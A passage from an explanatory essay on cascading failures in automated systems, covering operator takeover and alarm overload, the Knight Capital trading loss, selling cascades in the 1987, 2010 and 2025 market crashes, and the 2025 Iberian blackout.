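Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, and studied what happened when it failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on.

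How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people had stopped working through the problem themselves and were passively following the program's work. This supports Bainbridge's point about the operator's picture of the process, though the study used a navigation task, which is very different from running a control room in an emergency.

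A design that leaves operators part of the work might keep them ready to intervene. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this idea by dividing the work between person and computer in several ways, using a task that changed as people worked on it. The idea is plausible, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically examined the effect of the degree of automation, and that their results were somewhat mixed.

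Much of the newer work concerns cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Researchers distinguish the takeover time, which is how long the driver needs, from the time budget, which is how long the situation allows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews both, along with how well drivers perform once they have control. Performance matters because a driver can grab the wheel quickly and still steer the wrong way.

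*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier experiments, many of them in simulators, showing that takeover time depends strongly on conditions. Takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe, because the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation also affect the result. Most studies also report averages, which can hide slow drivers. An average of five seconds can come from ten drivers who each take five seconds, or from nine who take three and one who takes 23. Allowing ten seconds would give everyone in the first group enough time, but not the slowest driver in the second.

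Drivers also have an easier task than most operators in a cascade. The car alerts them when they need to take over, they can usually see the hazard, and their options are mainly braking and steering. Control-room staff may have to work out which of several hundred devices needs attention, so drivers' takeover times probably understate how long those staff need.

### When the alarms multiply

People can't watch a quiet screen attentively for hours, so control rooms use alarms to help them notice problems sooner. But each response in a cascade may raise its own alarm, so the number of alarms grows with the cascade while the operator's reading speed stays the same. Suppose an operator can handle six alarms a minute. If 20 arrive every minute, 140 are waiting after ten minutes, and the one that points to the cause could be anywhere among them.

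Too many alarms made the operators' response less effective before the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes. The control panel's graphics also gave the operators no overview of the process. The control system indicated that a valve was open when it was shut, the reverse of the misleading light at Three Mile Island.

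Besides the alarm problems, the HSE lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators would still have had to recognize that a valve reading was false.

Software could sort the alarms and show only the most likely cause, but operators would then depend on another automatic system. Bainbridge recommended some form of alarm analysis for large plants, because operators cannot otherwise get to the right part of the plant quickly, but she also asked who would notice when the alarm system itself was not working properly.

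### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

The code, called Power Peg, was part of a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had completed a customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. Because of this change, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

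In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. Knight intended it to replace old code called Power Peg, and reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had activated Power Peg. A technician did not install the new code on one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

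At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff. It sent 97 messages that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent out orders repeatedly. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which produced more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

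At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Because of this mix, they could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. Their monitoring program did not generate automatic alerts about the firm's exposure or display the limits on each account, and its reports became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

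The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit in less than a second.

Staff then tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Suspecting the most recent change was understandable, but that code had kept the flag from activating Power Peg on those servers. Once it was gone, further customer orders set off the fault on all eight servers instead of one.

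Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One trading group elsewhere in the firm did have an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems had adequate controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets, neither admitting nor denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

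In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, which gave some traders better prices and others worse ones. But the trades came from one firm's router repeating the same action, so the case is better evidence about how long operators take to intervene than about cascades. It was also easier to stop than a cascade between firms, because Knight could have ended it alone by disconnecting its router.

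### Who may stop the system, and at what cost

Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted the orders that most of its servers were handling correctly. The router usually accounted for about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so customers would have noticed. A technician who disconnected it over a harmless glitch would have had to justify the interruption.

Sensible people wait too long to stop a system because they can be blamed for stops that were worth making. Suppose a needless stop costs $1 million and an unstopped fault costs $460 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 460, or about 0.2%. An operator who stops the system whenever the chance is just above that level will stop it needlessly about 459 times out of 460. Each needless stop has a visible cost and a person to blame, while nobody sees the loss that a correct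 stop prevented. If managers judge operators by the number of needless stops, operators will learn to wait for more evidence.

Waiting can be reasonable, since operators may learn in another minute whether the fault is real. But at Knight, another minute cost about ten times as much as the needless stop in this example.

An operator who lacks the authority to stop a system has to find someone who has it, and that person may have to start the diagnosis over. Bainbridge pointed out that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge and skills will not be ready to take over. But owners have reasons to restrict who can override automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

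*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) discusses research on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting, where crews have had few accidents for long periods despite the dangers. These crews let the people with the most expertise handle an incident, whatever their rank. Min and Borch caution that most of the organisations in this research are public bodies that rarely face competitors or shareholders. A trading firm that stops for every doubtful signal loses business to competitors that keep trading.

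When the systems in a cascade belong to many owners, nobody may have the authority to stop all of them. Suppose that 100 similar firms take part in a cascade with a branching ratio of 1.5. If one firm switches off its system, the ratio falls to about 1.485 and the cascade keeps growing. More than a third of the firms would have to stop before the ratio fell below 1. A firm that stops alone therefore loses the use of its system and barely slows the cascade.

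Min and Borch argue that one firm's careful practices can, under certain conditions, add to the market's instability. For example, a firm that withdraws to protect itself leaves fewer buyers for everyone else. Their argument draws on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm.

### When hesitation helps

Human slowness can also keep a cascade from growing. A person who has to approve a response adds delay and may refuse, which lowers the branching ratio. Suppose each automatic response would trigger 1.5 others on average. If people had to approve each one and refused 40% of them, the ratio would fall to 0.9, and cascades would average ten events. Refusals have mattered in practice, as when officers doubted missile warnings that turned out to be false.

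Delay alone can prevent a cascade when the trigger is brief. If a car alarm sounded only after its owner looked out of the window and pressed a button, a neighbour's thirty-second siren would usually end before she reached the window. Most owners would also see that nobody was stealing the car.

This is a strong argument against automating every response just because it is possible. It applies less well to protective responses, such as inserting the rods that stop a nuclear reaction, where pausing to think may do more harm than a false alarm. It also depends on people being calmer than machines, but frightened traders set off one another's sales long before computers did.

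Approval helps only if people refuse often enough. With a refusal rate of 5% instead of 40%, the branching ratio in the example would be 1.425 and the cascade would still grow. Low refusal rates are likely when responses come quickly. As Bainbridge argued, if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

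Taking time to think can help operators avoid a harmful response, but it also lets a cascade continue when they need to stop it. The same people may face both choices within minutes. Knight's staff would have done better to disconnect the router quickly and to think longer before removing code from seven working servers.

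## Financial markets: rules that sell when prices fall

Knight Capital's router kept sending orders regardless of price. Many other trading rules respond to prices, and several common ones sell after a fall. Each sale pushes the price down a little further, which can trigger another rule.

The simplest of these rules is the stop-loss order, an instruction to sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level. Someone who bought a share at $100 might set the level at $90, hoping to lose no more than $10. When the price reaches $90, the order usually sells the share at the best price available, which may be far below $90.

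Margin rules apply to traders who take positions larger than their own money could buy. A trader might put up $1,000 of margin, or security, for a position worth $10,000. If the price falls by 10%, her $1,000 is gone, and someone else bears any further loss. To prevent that, the exchange or broker sells the position a little earlier, whether or not she agrees. Traders call this forced sale a liquidation.

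Investors who want to keep their shares but limit their losses can hedge by selling futures, contracts that fix the price of a later trade. This limits their losses because the seller of a future gains when the price falls. A hedging rule may require an investor to sell more futures the further the market drops.

These sellers often sell to market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell throughout the day and earn the small gap between the two prices. Market makers' programs are commonly set to offer to trade less, or to stop trading, when prices move unusually fast. A sharp fall can therefore drive away buyers just as it triggers more selling.

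Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, writes the branching ratio of such a cascade as a product of two measurable quantities:

λ = *k* · *ρ*

Here the ratio counts dollars of forced selling instead of events. The first factor, *k*, is the fraction by which the price falls for each dollar sold. The second, *ρ*, is the dollar amount of forced selling that a fall triggers, divided by the fractional fall in price.

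Suppose that $10 million of selling lowers the price by 1%, and that each 1% fall triggers another $5 million of sales. The ratio of each round of selling to the one before it is 0.5, so an initial sale of $10 million leads to $20 million of sales in total. If half the buyers then leave, the same $10 million might lower the price by 2% and trigger another $10 million of sales. The ratio is now 1, even though no seller has changed a rule.

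### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Many large investors were using a hedging method called portfolio insurance.

An investor who fears a fall can buy a put option, which gives her the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. Portfolio insurance imitated such an option with a formula. The investor sold shares or index futures as the market fell and bought them back as it rose. Each time the market fell and recovered, she lost a little by selling low and buying high. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, from stories.finance, explains that these losses were supposed to add up to less than the price of a real option, which they would if the market turned out calmer than option prices implied.

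Portfolio insurers had to find buyers while the market was falling, whereas the seller of a real put option agrees in advance to take the loss. Finding buyers is hardly a problem when one fund uses the formula, but according to the same account, by a member of the official task force on the crash, $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were hedged this way. If the formula required funds to sell 2% of their holdings after each 1% fall in prices, each such fall would have led to $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion of new sales.

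The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up in November 1987 under Nicholas Brady, reported two months later. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), it concluded that portfolio insurance had contributed to the severity of the crash both directly and indirectly, and that the market was vulnerable to a repeat without new safeguards. The direct contribution was the insurers' own sales. A known formula can also have indirect effects, because other traders can estimate how much the insurers still have to sell, then sell first or wait to buy.

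GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, attributed the crash to economic, political, psychological and trading factors. This is compatible with the task force's conclusion, since bad news can start a fall that hedging rules then deepen. It is hard to say how far prices would have fallen without portfolio insurance, because portfolio insurers and frightened investors were selling into the same market.

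### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The 2010 flash crash left far better records. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%. Offers to buy E-minis, the Chicago futures on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

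At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed Financial, which said it had been worried that Europe's crisis would spread to the United States. The company could have entered the orders by hand or asked a dealer to arrange the sale, but it chose an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. The sale took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

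Tying sales to volume is less cautious than it seems. A busy market can usually absorb more sales, but volume includes every trade, and the same contract can change hands many times without reaching anyone who wants to keep it. If each contract the algorithm sold changed hands *m* times in the following minute, those trades would raise the algorithm's next target by 0.09*m* contracts for each contract sold, so the loop gain would be above 1 if *m* were 12 or more.

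Many of the first buyers of the contracts were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, and the fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The E-mini's price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

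The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close substitute, where it costs more. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper E-minis while selling either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds all of those shares. This pushed SPY down by about 3% too.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all E-mini trading. They traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

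Then, at 2:45:28, the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that this safeguard is meant to prevent chains of stop orders from moving the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then reopened the market with the kind of auction it uses every day. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

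The fund's algorithm was still selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, at roughly 2,600 a minute, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute. Prices rose despite the faster selling because enough buyers had returned to absorb sales that would probably have caused panic a few minutes earlier.

The five-second pause may have given buyers time to return. The CFTC and SEC report that selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew during the pause. But this is weak evidence that the pause caused the recovery, because it is only one case and the low price might have attracted buyers anyway.

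### When each firm pauses on its own

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. At about 2:45, many market makers' programs paused because prices had moved past limits the firms had set. The pauses were meant to let staff check what was happening before trading resumed.

The staff told the regulators that they had wondered whether the prices were data errors, how much their firms had already lost, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Because so many kinds of securities had fallen together, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms then offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could handle only some of the stocks they usually traded.

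Trading firms also did not know which trades the exchanges would later cancel. Suppose a firm bought a share at 70% below its normal price and sold it a minute later at 20% below. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold a share it did not own and would have to buy one at the recovered price. This risk gave firms a good reason not to buy even shares that were obviously cheap.

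Meanwhile, falling prices were still triggering many small investors' stop-loss orders. Firms that would normally have filled these orders themselves sent most of them to the public exchanges, where few buyers remained. For some shares, the only bids and offers left were stub quotes, placeholders at extreme prices that market makers posted because they were required to quote a price, so some trades went through at a cent a share and others at $100,000.

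More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00, most prices were back to normal.

The pause in Chicago and the firms' own pauses had opposite effects because the exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, while a market maker that paused removed a buyer and left the stop-loss orders in place. The CFTC and SEC note that one firm's withdrawal may make little difference to the market, but a crisis can develop when many withdraw at once.

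### The dispute over what caused the flash crash

The official account puts the fund's sale at the start of the chain, but also describes a market already short of buyers. The day after the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton said in *Crash Cart* (2010), "There was no one culprit."

The fund's sale of 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day. But most of those trades were between people who meant to sell again soon, so it is more useful to compare the sale with how much the intermediaries were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on that day or the three days before. The fund's order was more than 12 times as large. In the 13 minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, which was also far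 more than the intermediaries would hold.

To study whether high-frequency traders were to blame, the researchers used records of every E-mini trade, including the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts bought and sold constantly, rarely held large positions, and made up about a third of trading on the three earlier days.

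In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The traders' programs often took the last offers to buy at a given price just before that price fell. On the three earlier days, they made about 55% of the sales that used up those last offers, compared with 34% of all sales that took existing offers to buy. In a calm market, this moves the price slightly sooner than it otherwise would, but when few buyers are left, it can speed up a fall.

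In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues make a narrower claim. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found that the relationship did not differ significantly between the crash and the three days before. The slower market makers' behaviour did change. The researchers draw no conclusion about causes from this comparison, because prices and holdings influence each other.

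A rule can do harm without changing if the market changes. A program that sells whenever it holds more than a few thousand contracts may be harmless one day but harmful the next, if others no longer want to buy. The finding is good evidence that these firms did not panic or start behaving differently, but it does not establish that the crash would have happened without them. The study also does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the study.

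Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, call the event a cautionary tale about highly fragmented markets. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary, they argue that the link arbitrage normally maintains between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. E-minis trade on one exchange, while SPY and individual shares trade on many. If arbitrageurs stop buying E-minis and selling shares, demand for shares no longer supports the E-mini's price, and buyers in the futures market have to absorb the E-mini sales alone.

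The regulators' evidence on this point is mixed. Arbitrage firms told them in interviews that they had still been buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares, but the same report suggests that prices moved too fast for arbitrageurs to buy enough. These statements could both be true if arbitrage still tied futures prices to share prices, but less closely than usual.

Researchers have also disagreed about how the fund's algorithm sold. The market data company Nanex argued that the algorithm never placed orders that would trade immediately, but waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's own trades and found that half its sell orders were market orders, which take the best available price at once.

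In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about how many people want to buy or sell. The authorities alleged that Sarao's large sell orders contributed to the market imbalance on 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

Sarao's plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not that he caused the crash. An unfilled order is not a sale, so it can lower the price only if other traders or their programs react to it. He also used the method on many other days when no crash followed. He may have made a fragile market somewhat more fragile.

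The same fund company had earlier sold at least as many contracts without a crash, when its traders and algorithms took price and time into account. The market was also calmer then, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered. Still, a rule that sets sales by trading volume, with no price limit, looks like an avoidable weakness, whoever else contributed to the crash.

### Forced sales in crypto markets, October 2025

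On 10 October 2025, the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese imports, and the prices of cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The usual figure for the liquidations that followed is more than $19 billion within 24 hours, the largest one-day total in crypto's history. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) cites an article by the consultancy FTI for this figure.

The figure is best read as an estimate. Garcia Seuma's earlier *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance, one of the major exchanges, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, so outsiders cannot rebuild the total from public data. The figure also measures the size of the positions, not the money traders lost. The trader with $1,000 of margin and a $10,000 position would add $10,000 to the figure.

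Most of this trading takes place in perpetual futures, which have no end date. A trader puts up margin, gains or loses as the coin's price moves, and can keep the position open for as long as the margin lasts. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's. In an ordinary market, if a customer owes more than her margin, her broker can pursue her for the rest. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that this is often impossible in crypto systems where users keep control of their own assets. Such an exchange therefore needs rules that restore its balance immediately.

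The first of these rules is liquidation, which *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes as keeping an exchange solvent, meaning that its assets exceed what it owes traders. The exchange tries to sell the failing position on its order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell. If there are too few buyers, a backstop reserve may take over the position instead.

When these measures are not enough, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions to cover losses. Every futures contract has two sides, and one trader's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Ann bets on a rise and Ben on a fall. The price collapses and wipes out Ann's margin, and nobody will take over her position. The exchange then closes Ben's winning position against hers at a price set by its rules. Ben keeps his gain up to that point but cannot profit from any further fall.

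Auto-deleveraging avoids selling Ann's position into the falling market, but it can lead to other sales. Ben may have bet on a fall only to offset losses on bitcoin he owned. Once the exchange closes his position, he is exposed to any further drop and may sell his bitcoin.

On the exchange Hyperliquid, the busiest part of this process took five minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) estimates that this rule closed about $2.05 billion of positions on 10 October, and examines three waves within a window that began at 21:16 UTC. The first wave totaled $177 million, mainly in smaller coins such as PUMP and FARTCOIN, the second totaled $93 million, and the third totaled $387 million, mainly in large coins such as bitcoin and ether. Prices were falling across the whole exchange, so the order of the waves does not by itself show that one caused the next.

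### A low branching ratio on one exchange

Hyperliquid makes every open position and forced trade public, so Garcia Seuma could measure both *k* and *ρ* during the crash. The resulting branching ratio was 0.03 the day before the crash and reached 0.20 in the half hour from 20:50 UTC, when most of the forced selling happened, before falling again. Even the peak is far below the 0.95 that Filimonov and Sornette estimated for the 2010 flash crash, though their estimate is based on price changes instead of forced sales.

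A second calculation gave a similar answer. Forced sales on the order book came to $644 million in that half hour and $733 million from 20:50 until the next day. Dividing the second amount by the first gives 1.14, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.12. But this treats all $644 million as an outside shock. Automatic liquidations can follow one another within seconds, so the half hour may contain many generations of a cascade that the calculation misses.

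The product of *k* and *ρ* doesn't have this problem, but it is a narrow measure. It is roughly the share of Hyperliquid's price fall that forced sales on Hyperliquid explain, and prices there also fell because of selling on other exchanges. Suppose each dollar of forced selling triggered another $0.20 on each of six similar exchanges. An analyst who looked at only one exchange would find a ratio of 0.2, but the ratio for the whole market would be 1.2. Garcia Seuma accepts that a low ratio on one exchange does not rule out a cascade across all of them.

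The ratio was low partly because of the backstop. After 20:50, it took over 63% of the value of all forced sales, and these positions never reached the order book. In the worst minute, 21:19, the exchange force-sold $641 million, and the backstop took $576 million of it. If everything had gone to the order book and each dollar sold had lowered the price as much as before, the ratio in the first half hour would have been about 0.5 instead of 0.2. It might well have been higher, since buyers would have run out sooner.

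Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a backstop have higher ratios. He contrasts Hyperliquid with Binance, which later paid $283 million in reimbursements. Binance let traders use certain other tokens as margin and valued them at their prices on its own market. When those prices fell, traders' margin shrank even if their positions had not changed, which could trigger further liquidations. Testing the prediction would require the records that Binance no longer publishes.

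He also looked at six earlier crypto crashes, beginning in May 2022, to see whether the ratio gave any warning. It gave little, because it was higher before the crash than before a typical fall of similar depth that led to no cascade in only four of the seven cases. The branching model also requires a higher ratio to go with more severe amplification, but this did not hold across 157 observations. One reason is that when a fall would trigger more forced sales, each dollar sold usually moved the price less, so the product of the two factors changed little.

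In all seven crashes, each dollar of selling moved the price more once the crash was under way. On Binance, this effect averaged between 1.2 and 3.5 times its usual level over six hours. On Hyperliquid, a more direct measure of trading costs averaged between 3.2 and 9.1 times its normal level. The 2010 fall was also steepest when almost no buyers were left.

Garcia Seuma thinks a map of the prices at which positions would be liquidated might be more informative than any single ratio. If few traders face liquidation after a 5% fall but many do after a 10% fall, an average over the whole range would not show the danger. He has not tested this idea. Anyone could draw such a map for Hyperliquid from public records, but on an exchange that keeps its customers' positions private, only the exchange can.

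## Power grids: how protective disconnections spread

A forced sale protects an exchange from one trader's losses but lowers the price for everyone else. Similarly, generators, lines and transformers on a power grid disconnect automatically when conditions could damage them, and each disconnection can make conditions worse for the equipment that stays connected.

Voltage is like the pressure in a water pipe. Excessive voltage can break through insulation and form a dangerous arc, while low voltage can damage motors. Frequency is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. The large generators in a connected grid all turn in step with it. Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and the reverse happens if generation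 exceeds demand.

Besides the power that heats a kettle, alternating current carries energy that flows into the electric and magnetic fields around equipment and back out many times a second. Engineers call this flow reactive power. Equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that a power line supplies reactive power when lightly loaded and absorbs it when heavily loaded. Reducing the load on a line therefore tends to raise the voltage.

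A protective relay measures the voltage, current or frequency at a piece of equipment and opens a switch to disconnect it when the reading crosses a threshold, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second. Engineers say that the equipment trips. Owners want this protection because running at the wrong frequency can damage a turbine's blades, and a new turbine usually costs much more than a few hours offline. An overloaded line also needs protection because it heats up, stretches and may sag into a tree.

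When a line trips, its current immediately shifts to the remaining lines, which may then overload, like the pumps described earlier. Disconnections can also spread through changes in voltage. Suppose three solar plants each absorb enough reactive power to lower the local voltage by 5 kilovolts (kV), and each trips at 440 kV. At 436 kV, all three keep running. If a loose wire disconnects one of them, the voltage rises to 441 kV and the other two trip. This leaves all three plants safe but raises the voltage to 451 kV for everyone else.

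Grid operators run the system so that it can survive the failure of any one generator or line. The North American rules in force in 2003 gave them up to 30 minutes after a failure to restore this margin. This approach works well if failures are independent and rare, but not if the first failure causes the second within seconds.

### Half an hour before the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people, some of whom waited up to 16 hours for power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls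 the blackout the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

The morning had been fairly ordinary, although the voltage had become more variable. At 12:03, power on the Iberian grid began to swing back and forth about once every 1.6 seconds. This oscillation lasted five minutes, and the panel traced it to power-electronic converters in southern Spain. A slower oscillation ran from 12:19 to 12:22. It was of a well-known kind in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. Operators cannot safely ignore such swings, because they can grow until relays disconnect the lines between regions.

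The Spanish and French operators followed a prearranged protocol. They reduced Spain's exports and reconnected lines inside the country, and the oscillations died down. But reducing exports left less power for the lines to carry, and reconnecting lines spread that power over more of them, so the lines were more lightly loaded and the voltage rose. ENTSO-E describes this rise as a natural result of the measures and says the voltage stayed within the operating range. By 12:32 it had settled below 420 kV, the usual European upper limit for lines with a nominal voltage of 400 kV.

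Spain lowers high voltages with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of these reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, still only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected.

### From one transformer to two countries

From 12:32:00, the voltage rose at many points in the grid. Large renewable plants had cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they generated. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW, whatever the voltage was. The cut in output therefore reduced the reactive power they absorbed, which pushed the voltage up. If the plants had adjusted to the voltage, they could have absorbed more as it rose, which would have counteracted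 the rise through negative feedback.

Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW for unknown reasons. Local networks also drew about 317 MW more from the high-voltage grid, partly because high voltage caused rooftop solar systems to disconnect. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of these systems.

The large disconnections then followed quickly.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar power trips near Granada |
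| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power starts to trip in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The first of these trips happened at a transformer that connected several plants to the 400 kV grid. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the overvoltage protection acted on the transformer's 220 kV side while the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV. An operator checking the 400 kV grid would therefore have found nothing out of range when the first plants disconnected. The panel found that the voltage controls in some local networks behind such connection points did not match the needs of the wider system.

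The second large trip came nineteen seconds after the first, and the third only about one second later. Each trip removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. The loss of generation also lowered the frequency, and the Iberian generators fell out of step with the others in Europe. Relays then cut the lines to France. The link to Morocco had tripped slightly earlier because of the low frequency.

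These last disconnections, made by relays at the border, kept the cascade from going further. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe was hardly affected. The relays were protecting equipment by fixed rules, as were the plants in Spain that had made the cascade larger by tripping.

*Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces a section of the final report in which the panel states that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure the blackout involved no overvoltage violation.

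### Thresholds with no room between them

Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV for short periods. Its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. At the highest permitted voltage, the margin before generators were allowed to disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some and zero for others. With a limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

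Protection settings include a delay as well as a voltage threshold, so that a brief spike can pass without a disconnection. EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, gives typical settings for Spanish wind and solar plants. On the 400 kV grid, most would trip after about one second at 1.11 times the nominal voltage, or 444 kV, and after about 0.2 seconds at 1.2 times the nominal voltage. The panel found some plants that tripped with no delay, and others whose thresholds were lower than the rules allowed.

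Such settings can go unnoticed for years if a plant that trips on an ordinary day simply reconnects. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected trip, including those that cause no wider trouble.

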